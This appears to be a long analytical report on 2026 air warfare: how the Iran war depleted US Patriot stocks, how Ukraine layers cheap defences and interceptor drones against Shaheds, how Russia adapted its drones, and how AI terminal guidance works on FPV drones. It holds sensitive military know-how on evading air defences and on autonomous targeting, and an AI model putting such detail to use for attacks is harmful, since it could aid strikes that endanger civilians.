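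The evidence on what Iran has left fits a mixture of these. Cooper said the campaign had damaged or destroyed more than 85 per cent of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry, through over 1,450 strikes on factories (CBS News, 2026). His forces also made more than 450 strikes on missile systems and storage and about 800 on drone units and their depots (NTD's *CENTCOM Commander Says Reports Iran Has Regained Access to Missile Sites* (2026)). Yet in May US intelligence thought Iran still had about 70 per cent of its prewar missiles, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Iran retained thousands of missiles and one-way attack drones, according to Fox News. Both accounts can be true, because a damaged factory may still produce some weapons and soldiers can dig out buried missiles. Iran seems to have lost more of its ability to launch and replace missiles than of its missile stockpile.

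Iran used up a large part of its enemies' interceptors by firing ballistic missiles, which are also hard to replace, and it exposed its launchers to attack each time it fired. Its cheap drones got through more often than the missiles, at least in the Emirates, and threatened refineries, airports and ports in several countries at once.

Park of CSIS was more reassuring, judging in July that the air defence had been largely successful and that Iran's attacks had been "unable to diminish U.S. and coalition operations". The record of the first campaign supports this. American forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day and were still striking 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day. By the end of March, Israel was flying only half as many strikes as at the start, but a US official attributed this to the strain of also fighting in Lebanon and Yemen.

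It is less convincing for the summer. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026), the New York Times reported on 25 July that Trump had shelved plans to escalate against Iran, partly because interceptor stocks were low. Mark Cancian, Park's co-author at CSIS, told ABC News that worry about munitions had probably contributed to the pause in the bombing, along with other considerations. He and a retired admiral said that the United States could still return to full-scale war if the president chose. Still, if the Times report is right, Iran's missiles helped to limit the bombing in July by running down interceptor stocks, although they had not slowed it in March.

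The number of targets bombed also doesn't measure what the war cost Iran's neighbours. High interception rates did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz or bring down the price of oil. A tanker's owner may avoid the strait after one drone hits, even if the defenders stopped the previous twenty.

### What Ukraine and Asia went without

By April, Ukraine had received more than 600 Patriot missiles from all its allies over the whole war, about half as many as the United States used against Iran in 39 days. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Trump has blamed the shortage on the previous administration's transfers to Ukraine. Those transfers reduced the stock, but Ed Arnold of RUSI said that governments had planned for them, whereas the Iran war depleted it quickly and unexpectedly.

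In one weekend in May, Russia fired 30 ballistic and three hypersonic missiles at Ukraine. Firing two Patriot interceptors at each would take 66, more than Lockheed makes in a month for all its customers. Zelensky wrote to Trump that week about "Patriot batteries with no missiles loaded". Ukraine would have been short of interceptors even without the Iran war, so the war can't fully explain why Ukraine stopped so few ballistic missiles that spring. But the war did move Ukraine further back in the queue for new interceptors. European governments have since paid for extra deliveries from American stocks, which brought some relief, though Park warns that Washington may delay future deliveries to meet its own needs first.

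Other European countries are affected too. A US defence official called the shortage of Patriots in Europe "beyond critical", according to an Associated Press report published by Gulf News, *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). A NATO spokesman denied this and said the alliance had enough to defend itself and still donate to Ukraine. Another official at NATO confirmed that Patriot stocks were low, so the disagreement may be about how low is dangerous.

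American forces in the western Pacific would need the same interceptors against China, which has thousands of missiles. The Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion of American arms, including Patriots, and its deputy foreign minister told Axios that resupply would be very difficult once an invasion began. Japan may have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawks. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London expects allies to compete for limited shipments into the late 2020s (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

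It is much harder to judge whether this makes a war with China more likely. CSIS sees several years of greater risk, but notes that China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and fought it badly. Chinese commanders have now watched American forces in action against Iran, and CSIS thinks the difference in experience may deter them until the missiles are replaced.

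## Cheaper ways to stop cheap drones

No country can afford to fire a Patriot at every Shahed, so Ukraine defends its cities in layers. Crews try to find a drone early, work out whether it is armed, and stop it with the cheapest weapon that is likely to work. They save the expensive missiles for whatever the cheaper weapons can't stop.

Several mediocre layers can add up to a good defence. Suppose jammers, gunners and interceptor drones each stop half of the drones that reach them. Of 100 drones, 50 get past the jammers, 25 past the gunners and 12 or 13 past the interceptors, so the missile batteries face only an eighth of the raid. Ukraine stopped 80.2 per cent of Russia's drones and missiles in December 2025 and 89.9 per cent in March 2026, although Russia launched a record 6,462 one-way attack drones that March, according to Defence Ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks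 air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026).

### Finding drones and spotting decoys

A propeller-driven Shahed is loud, so Ukraine listens for it with microphones on poles. Software recognises the engine, and several microphones together give the drone's course. In 2024 General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these sensors at $400 to $500 each. They transmit no radar beam that Russia could trace, but their range is only a few kilometres, and shorter in strong wind. Sound also takes about 15 seconds to reach a microphone 5 kilometres away. In that time an early Shahed, which flew at about 185 kilometres an hour, moves 750 metres, and a jet at 500 kilometres an hour moves 2 kilometres.

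Radar gives a more exact position, as well as height and speed, and works in fog and darkness, but it needs a clear line of sight to the target. On flat ground, a radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone at an altitude of 100 metres from at most about 54 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides the drone beyond that distance. That gives about 17 minutes' warning of a Shahed and six or seven minutes' warning of a jet-powered drone. Ukraine has also been short of radars, according to Euromaidan Press.

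Telling armed drones from decoys is harder than detecting them. Russia launches a cheap type called the Italmas alongside the Gerberas, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Crews can compare speed, height and engine noise, or look closely through an interceptor's camera. Mistaking an armed drone for a decoy may kill someone, so crews have good reason to shoot at any drone they are unsure about. The defence therefore needs weapons cheap enough to use on decoys.

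### Jammers, guns, rockets and lasers

Crews can jam the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, or spoof them by transmitting false ones, so that the drone miscalculates its position and flies off course. One transmitter can affect every drone within its range for little more than the price of electricity. But a diverted drone still comes down somewhere with its warhead, and newer antennas are harder to spoof. According to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), Ukrainian crews also use electronic warfare and AI to steer drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors are more likely to catch them.

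Mobile fire groups shoot at drones with heavy machine guns, usually from pickup trucks. A burst costs a few hundred dollars at most, but the guns are only effective to about 2 kilometres, while anti-aircraft cannon reach 3 or 4 kilometres. Fast drones can cut a fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026). Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands a machine-gun crew near Kyiv, told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that defending against jet-powered drones was "like chasing a pig in the forest". The drones flew too high and too fast for his guns. Automatic turrets aim faster than gunners can, and Ukraine has hundreds in service, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*.

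Aircraft can fly a gun to the drone instead of waiting for it to pass. Helicopters sometimes destroy up to 40 per cent of the drones in their areas, and converted civilian planes do similar work but cost much less to fly than a fighter. Ukraine's F-16s carry the AGR-20, an unguided rocket fitted with a kit that steers it to a spot the crew marks with a laser. Published prices are mostly between $20,000 and $40,000, and the flight can cost as much as the rocket. The pilot also has to get within a few kilometres of the drone. All aircraft are less useful in bad weather, and each country has a limited number of them.

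Lasers heat a drone until its skin or electronics fail. The British government says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. According to CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025), early tests by Ukraine and Britain suggest a range of several kilometres. But fog, rain and cloud weaken the beam, and it has to stay on one drone long enough to burn it. UNITED24 Media's October 2026 list of weapons in use does not include lasers. *The New Salvo War* also recommends trying high-powered microwaves in Ukraine because they can disable several drones at once.

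Engineers can also protect the target itself. Concrete walls and steel cages around a transformer set off the warhead early or keep fragments out, and they need no crew. Nets over a road stop many FPV drones but not a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms. A whole power station is too large to enclose, but sheltering parts of it reduces the damage from a hit, which makes it easier to justify not firing a missile at the drone.

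### How an interceptor drone catches a Shahed

An interceptor drone is a small, fast aircraft, usually electric, that a pilot flies into an enemy drone or detonates beside it. Ukraine began using interceptors at scale in 2024, and they started to bring down one-way attack drones in 2025, according to Gwara Media (2026).

Serdiuk's gunners watch a tablet that shows radar tracks, with a circle around the airspace they guard. Interceptor crews also work from the shared air-defence network. When a drone approaches, the pilot launches an interceptor and flies it up towards the point where their paths should cross. At first the pilot sees only sky and has to follow the radar track. At night the pilot needs a thermal camera, which shows the drone's hot engine.

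The Ukrainian company F-Drones makes an interceptor called the LITAVR, which can reach 300 kilometres an hour and a height of 9.5 kilometres. It has a range of 60 kilometres, stays up for 15 minutes at most and carries half a kilogram of explosive. When it chases a Shahed flying at 185 kilometres an hour, it closes the gap at 115 kilometres an hour. If the Shahed starts 5 kilometres ahead, the LITAVR catches it in just over two and a half minutes after flying 13 kilometres, well within its range. A jet flying at 450 or 500 kilometres an hour is too fast to catch from behind, so the pilot has to meet it from the front or side, which requires earlier warning and allows only one try.

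Making an electric interceptor faster is hard because drag rises steeply with speed, and the extra power overheats the motors and drains the battery. Climbing also uses charge, and propellers produce less thrust in thin air. Crews have begun training on a model that cools its batteries. General Cherry, another Ukrainian manufacturer, needed more heat-resistant materials for a version of its Bullet interceptor that should reach 450 kilometres an hour, according to *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026).

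Software helps most in the last 2 kilometres before the target. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) explains that the LITAVR's system marks a target from up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The pilot confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone steers itself towards it. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the charge.

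A pilot chasing a target from 2 kilometres behind has about a minute to correct mistakes. If the target is a jet approaching head-on at 500 kilometres an hour, the same gap closes at 222 metres a second, which leaves nine seconds. If the video arrives a tenth of a second late, the two aircraft are already 22 metres closer than they look. Software aboard the interceptor avoids the radio link's delay, and F-Drones has fitted it to every LITAVR made since March 2026 without raising the price.

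### Do they cost $2,500 and make 70 per cent of the kills?

The price often given for Ukraine's interceptors, $1,000 to $2,500, is right for some models but too low for others. The LITAVR costs 83,000 hryvnias, or about $1,840, but Air Force Times gives $3,000 to $5,000 for Ukrainian interceptors, and Merops, an American system that Ukraine has used, costs about $15,000. The blog Broad Horizon (2026), which repeats the lower price, also credits interceptors with over 70 per cent of all Shahed kills.

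The 70 per cent figure applies only to Kyiv and its outskirts in February 2026, as General Syrskyi made clear in a statement reported in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force, who put the share across the country at about 30 per cent.

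Other figures support the lower number. Syrskyi credited interceptors with destroying just over 1,500 drones in February. If Russia launched about as many drones that month as in December, and Ukraine stopped 85.6 per cent of them, then around 4,400 were stopped, about 34 per cent of them by interceptors. Some of the 1,500 were probably reconnaissance drones, which would lower the interceptors' share a little. In May Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the share had doubled in four months, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. It was presumably no more than 30 per cent at the start of that period, so it was probably no more than 60 per cent at the end.

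Success rates vary even more. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, puts mission success above 60 per cent, and President Zelensky has given a figure of 68 per cent. Yet those 1,500 kills in February took about 6,300 sorties, a success rate of 24 per cent. Bad weather that month explains part of the gap. The higher figures may also leave out flights in which the pilot never found a target.

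The table shows what a kill costs at each rate if every interceptor is lost, although some crews may recover drones that found nothing.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost per kill at 60% success | Cost per kill at 24% success |
|---|---|---|
| $1,840 (LITAVR) | $3,100 | $7,700 |
| $2,500 | $4,200 | $10,500 |
| $5,000 | $8,300 | $21,000 |
| $15,000 (Merops) | $25,000 | $63,000 |

The cost per kill exceeds the price of a $35,000 Shahed only for the most expensive interceptor at the lower success rate, and nobody has shown that Merops's success rate is that low.

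The available figures for late 2026 combine all defences and do not give a separate rate for interceptors. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Interceptors must have a lower success rate per launch, since crews often send more than one at a drone and other weapons stop some of the drones counted.

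### What the price per shot leaves out

Suppose a crew launches two $2,500 interceptors at a $35,000 Shahed. The crew spends $5,000, so the cost-exchange ratio is about 1 to 7 in the defender's favour. With two Patriot missiles, the ratio would be 229 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of success, the pair has an 84 per cent chance, and the cost per kill is about $6,000. Against a $3,000 decoy, the crew would spend only $2,000 more than the attacker.

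The crews' fixed costs narrow that advantage. Suppose that one position protects everything within 20 kilometres, or about 1,250 square kilometres. Ukraine's government controls very roughly 480,000 square kilometres, so covering all of it once would take about 380 positions. Suppose also, as an invented figure, that each position costs $1 million a year in radar, vehicles and wages. If interceptors made 30 per cent of about 6,000 kills a month, the average position would have 57 a year, and its running costs would add about $17,500 to the cost of each kill. A kill would then cost $23,500, and the defender would still come out ahead, but at a ratio of about 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 7.

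Positions also differ widely from the average. One on a main route to Kyiv may shoot down dozens of drones in a week, while one in a quiet region hardly fires. Ukraine can't remove the second without giving Russia a safe route for its drones.

Ukraine is shorter of crews than of interceptor drones. It made 40,000 interceptors in January, by the government's count, but flew fewer than a sixth as many in February. Cherevashenko called staffing the biggest challenge and invited gamers and IT specialists to apply. The government now lets private companies defend their own sites with Air Force weapons, under Air Force command. By the end of March, one company had shot down several drones and 13 more were joining.

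The network also depends on foreign technology. Restrictions on American satellite services in October showed how much Ukraine's interceptor crews rely on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

### How Russia adapted the Geran

Russia has found some way to counter nearly every layer of Ukraine's air defences. According to CSIS, Ukraine's monthly interception rate against Geran drones rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent that May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the increase to the layout of the drone's navigation antenna, which had two four-element modules side by side. Later Gerans had eight elements arranged in a circle, as the report recommended.

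The mobile-phone modems on the drones probably helped Russia to map the defences. If a drone stopped transmitting before it reached its target, operators could infer that something had shot it down and route later drones around that area. Russian factories also painted the drones black for night attacks. In 2025 Russia began flying some Shaheds higher, beyond the reach of short-range weapons and through gaps in Ukraine's radar coverage. Others fly very low, and in March 2026 Syrskyi was still working with manufacturers on how interceptors could hit them at that height.

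Russia also sends more drones at once. Its large mixed attacks averaged around 100 drones and missiles in 2022 and nearly 300 by 2025. In one 24-hour period in March 2026 it launched 982, of which Ukraine says it stopped 931. A crew that needs several minutes for each chase can still be busy with one drone while others fly past. *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that in August Russia spread its launches over the whole day. That tires the crews and keeps cities under air-raid alert for hours.

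In 2025 Russian crews began arming a few Gerans with R-60 air-to-air missiles or shoulder-launched Verbas, to use against helicopters and interceptors. Within four months other Gerans carried dummy missiles. Helicopter pilots can't tell the dummies from real missiles and have to keep their distance from both, so a dummy gives much of the protection for almost no money. In March 2026 one Geran carried two FPV drones on its back.

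Russia's most effective change to its attack drones has been the jet engine. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, criticise Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jet drones. They count about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Russia had launched another 2,500 by 30 August. Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that eight companies had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but in combat speed alone wasn't enough to catch a jet Geran. A faster interceptor also needs earlier warning and better guidance, because its pilot has less time to aim.

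Newer interceptors have begun to work. In one engagement, a unit destroyed five targets with five Bars interceptors, an encouraging result from a very small sample. Ukraine was testing five types of fast interceptor in early October and expected to have about 400 of one model by the end of the month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). Russia launched roughly 4,000 jet drones that month, so even if each of the 400 had destroyed one, they would have stopped only a tenth. In late November, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that bureaucracy and shortages were still holding back mass production.

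### Interceptors for the Gulf

Less than two weeks into the war with Iran, the United States and its allies were asking Ukraine for help, according to Livingstone's *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (2026). About a dozen Gulf countries approached Kyiv, which had signed defence deals with Saudi Arabia and Qatar by early April. Zelensky said that with enough money Ukraine could make 2,000 interceptors a day and export half of them. Later that month, Ukrainian officials were still describing Middle Eastern interest in the interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

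Broad Horizon reports that interceptors from Ukraine were already protecting American troops in Jordan during the Iranian attacks, and that the Pentagon then moved to buy such systems in large numbers. It gives no number of launches or kills, so it supports the claim that the interceptors were there but doesn't show whether they worked.

The timing suggests they made little difference to the Gulf's results in the first campaign. The Emirates had already improved their record against drones by 9 March, two days before Livingstone's article on the requests for help. The Saudi and Qatari deals came shortly before the April ceasefire, leaving little time to train crews and connect them to radars.

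Merops would still save the United States and the Gulf states a lot of money if it works in the Gulf. Two interceptors cost $30,000, slightly less than one Shahed, while two of the AIM-120 missiles that pilots have fired at Iranian drones cost about $2 million. Geography may be a problem, because drones from Iran reach Dubai and Bahrain across open water, which gives crews on the shore less time than in Ukraine, where several crews can be placed one behind another along a drone's route over land.

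### Which threats are now cheap to stop

In most places where it has enough crews and warning, Ukraine now spends less to stop a propeller-driven Shahed than the drone costs. In late November it was stopping 91 per cent of drones without jet engines, largely without expensive missiles.

It is still unclear whether Ukraine can reliably stop jet-powered drones. In the last full week of November, jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the drones but almost four-fifths of those that got through. Ukraine has done much better at times, stopping 146 of 174 jets (84 per cent) in 12 daylight hours on 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). That rate was unusually high; the average for October was 66 per cent.

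Jet drones can be expensive to stop even when the interception rate is good. In September Ukraine relied mostly on fighter aircraft and air-defence missiles against them, at great expense, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, said in the same article that the cheapest versions of the components for a jet interceptor cost $15,000 to $20,000, and certified ones $45,000 to $100,000. If a jet Geran costs about $105,000, three times as much as a Shahed, two interceptors at $25,000 each would cost about half as much as the drone. Two at $100,000 each would cost nearly twice as much as the drone. Russia also has cheap Chinese engines that Ukraine can't get.

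Low-cost missiles designed to shoot down Shaheds may help. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats* reports that they were entering tests in spring 2026. But Russia's drones are getting faster. The newest jet drone may reach 1,000 kilometres an hour, and a Ukrainian lawmaker thinks the fastest drones will require missiles as well as interceptors, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*.

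There is no cheap way to stop a ballistic missile. At five times the speed of sound, it covers 2 kilometres in 1.2 seconds, too fast for an electric drone to intercept. Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Researchers at Frontline Data Lab estimate that Russia launched 331 over 83 days, so about 92 per cent got through. By that estimate, Russia was launching about 120 a month, while Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month. The Pentagon was delaying about 60 more, some of which European countries had already paid for.

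Ukraine is testing a cheaper missile for this job, with a target price of under $1 million. Broad Horizon gives a price of $1 million to $3 million for Iran's medium-range ballistic missiles. If Russia's cost about the same, two of the new Ukrainian missiles would cost about as much as one Russian ballistic missile.

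## How much the machines decide for themselves

People still steer most drones over the front in Ukraine, and the software on the others usually takes over only part of an attack. How far a drone flies alone is a poor guide to how much it decides. A drone that navigates itself to a factory 1,000 kilometres away may decide less than one that crosses a single field and selects a soldier as its target.

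### The parts of an attack

The table splits an attack into seven jobs. Its last column shows who does each one when a Ukrainian crew attacks with an ordinary FPV drone.

| Job | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Getting to the right area | The pilot |
| Search | Looking for anything worth attacking | The crew of a reconnaissance drone |
| Recognise | Working out what an object is | The same crew, the pilot and the command post |
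| Choose | Picking the object to attack | Usually an officer at the command post |
| Approve | Giving the final go-ahead | The officer or the pilot |
| Steer in | Flying the last few hundred metres | The pilot or, increasingly, software |
| Strike | Setting off the charge | A fuse, on impact |

Software can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A March 2025 CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, found AI helping with navigation, recognition and steering, but found no system that reliably did the whole sequence.

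People often blur these differences by calling a drone "autonomous" without saying what it does on its own. Ukrainian law does not define the word, and soldiers use it for almost any uncrewed machine. In September 2026 a Russian security source told the news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia flew autonomously. The source meant that they followed routes their crews had programmed, as the first Shaheds did in 2022.

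### Finding the way by camera

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can navigate using video of the ground. In visual odometry, the computer measures how far the ground shifts from one frame to the next and adds up the shifts. Small errors also add up, and if they come to 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone is a kilometre off course after 100 kilometres.

Map matching corrects the drift. The drone carries satellite pictures of its route, and its computer looks for where the camera's view matches them. This works best over roads, rivers and field edges, and badly in fog or over fresh snow, which hides those features. Height is also a problem for small drones, because details on the ground look smaller as the drone climbs. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, and the company later raised the limit to 300.

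Ukraine's long-range drones depend on this kind of navigation because they cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. CSIS describes flight plans with more than 1,000 waypoints, which steer the drone around air defences. By one account, the Lyutyi drone carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian refineries. When CSIS was writing, an operator still steered its final approach. Analysts had chosen the target long before and described the mission minute by minute in a 15-to-20-page document.

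### Recognising a target and steering into it

The software for an FPV drone runs on a circuit board smaller than a bar of soap. Most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The drone can't rely on sending its video to a data centre, because it needs the software most when jamming has cut the link. Developers therefore train small neural networks on a few kinds of object and compress the networks to fit the board. A larger network would recognise more but need a heavier computer and more power, leaving less weight for the warhead and less power for flight.

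The program first detects that something in the picture differs from its surroundings. It then classifies the object as, say, a truck or a person, and tracks it from frame to frame.

Classification fails when the object covers too few pixels. A cheap camera might record 640 pixels across with a 90-degree field of view. At 500 metres, its picture covers a width of one kilometre, so a truck 3 metres wide, seen from the front, spans about two pixels. At 100 metres, it spans about ten. A zoom lens helps, but the camera then covers a much narrower area and may miss the truck.

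This may explain why reports of recognition ranges differ so much. Developers told CSIS that their software recognised targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both claims could be true if they refer to different cameras.

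Terminal guidance is an easier problem, because the pilot has already found the target and the software only has to track it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its module works. The pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One program then follows the truck across the picture while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The module costs $50 to $100.

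The small jammers that soldiers mount on vehicles have a range of about 200 or 300 metres. If the pilot locks on at 400 metres, the drone is still out of range. At 100 kilometres an hour it has 14 seconds left to fly, and it can continue towards the target even if it loses the radio link. Another common Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, also has a cruise control for jamming earlier in the flight. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again.

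The software aims less precisely than a good pilot. It will probably hit the tank, but it may strike the thick armour instead of the engine. However, soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

### How the software fails

Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels rather than an object. When a truck drives into the shadow of a tree, its pixels change, and the tracker may end up following whatever still looks similar. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, The Fourth Law's main improvement is software that recognises the truck again when it comes out of the shadow.

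Tracking software can also switch from its target to another object. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet, a small Russian attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment.

A target crossing the drone's path is hard to hit because the drone has to aim at where the target will be. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 240 metres in the 14 seconds an FPV drone takes to fly 400 metres. Makers say their systems can hit vehicles moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour, but the manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said drones still had trouble homing in on anything that moved.

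Bad weather can disrupt a self-guided drone by blurring its camera. In one Ukrainian trial, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which had to find the same car by itself. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes, a long time over a front line, before it recovered and found the car without help.

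Deception also works against AI targeting, at least for a while. After Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews repainted aircraft to look less like the images stored in a drone. CSIS reports that software can identify some decoys that fool people. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, despite being trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

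Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but not yet a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Part of the reason is that Ukraine's huge collection of training video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras.

Mistakes matter far more when the software also does the searching. Suppose a drone flies over 100 vehicles and wrecks, of which five are real targets. Its software recognises 80 per cent of the real ones and mistakes 5 per cent of the rest for targets. It will then flag four real targets and about five false ones, so more than half of its choices are wrong, although the software sounds quite accurate. If a pilot checks each one, a false alarm costs a glance. If the drone attacks on its own, each false alarm costs a drone, and possibly the lives of people nobody meant to attack. (The numbers are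 invented, but the problem appears whenever real targets are rare.)

Terminal guidance spread years before drones that find their own targets, largely because the pilot's choice of target removes nearly all the false alarms before the software takes over.

### Cable or software

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming without the need for image-recognition software. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to cable when machine vision disappointed them in 2024 and early 2025, because cable was simple and they could produce it in large numbers.

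The two methods also differ in how much control the pilot has at the end of an attack. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone sees a clear picture until impact and can turn away if a civilian steps out of the truck or a soldier raises his hands. A drone that has locked on and lost its radio link will finish the attack whatever happens in those 14 seconds. If the link survives, the pilot of a VGI-9 drone can still make small corrections.

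Guidance software is cheaper and lighter than fibre-optic cable. Ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of an FPV drone when Jajcay was writing, while a guidance module adds $100 or less. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, says in EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that a shortage of optical fibre is also pushing units and manufacturers towards software. Azhnyuk sells the software and so has an interest in the claim, but a shortage is plausible because so much of the fibre comes from China.

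Cable is still in use. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's used it in April, though it doesn't explain where those numbers come from. Neither cable nor terminal guidance completely replaces the other. A cable lets the pilot look for a target far inside a jammed area, while terminal guidance helps only if the drone gets close enough for the pilot to see a target and lock on.

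### Do guided drones hit more often?

The most quoted figures come from the CSIS study of March 2025. It reports that autonomous navigation, which in the study includes terminal guidance, raises a drone's chance of success from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a crew can destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The second claim mostly restates the first, so the number of drones does not independently confirm the percentages. A crew that needs eight or nine drones per hit has a success rate of 11 to 13 per cent, and one with a rate of 70 to 80 per cent needs 1.3 or 1.4 on average. According to the study's summary, which Breaking Defense (2025) repeated, strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, but the study's ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to eight times.

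The percentages came from interviews, not a count of launches. CSIS says that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, which is stronger evidence than one seller's claim. But some of those companies sell the modules, and the interviewees may all have got the figures from the same source.

How much guidance improves the success rate depends on how often pilots succeed without it. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jajcay's team succeeded 43 per cent of the time, and would have reached 62 per cent without jamming. For a team like that, going from 43 to 80 per cent would nearly double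 the success rate.

Later figures are mixed. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module hit the target in all ten of its first test launches, RBC-Ukraine reports. Ukraine's Nemesis brigade then had about 50 per cent success in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 27 to 73 per cent, but the figures do show how far results can drop between a test range and the front.

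Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that another brigade's preliminary results rose from 20 to 80 per cent. He claimed more cautiously in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* that the system made strikes two to four times as effective for about 10 per cent more money. DroneXL (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports a hit rate above 70 per cent for the drones of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

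These rates may not measure the same thing. A maker can divide hits by the number of times a pilot locked on, but a brigade buying drones cares about hits per launch, which also counts drones that crashed on the way. Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that never gets near its target. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line, far from any target, made it hard to keep contact with drones from the moment of launch.

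Units also have an incentive to attribute kills to the software. Scroll.media reports that a confirmed kill with a guided drone earns one extra e-point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias (roughly $220) of equipment, which is more than twice the price of the module.

Guidance almost certainly helps where jamming is heavy, though most of this evidence fits a rough doubling of the hit rate better than a fivefold gain. A doubling would still justify the cost of the module. A $500 drone that hits 21 per cent of the time costs about $2,400 per hit, while the same drone with a $100 module and a 50 per cent hit rate costs $1,200 per hit.

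### From 10,000 drones to standard equipment

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it made that year. By the second half of 2025, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly for terminal guidance. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI on FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range drones to 2026. Neither source gives the share of all drones in use that have AI. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI, since companies need something to sell.

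Two of the best-known types come from Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy. One of them, the Bumblebee, is an FPV quadcopter. A source close to the company told Janes in April 2026 that Ukraine had been sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

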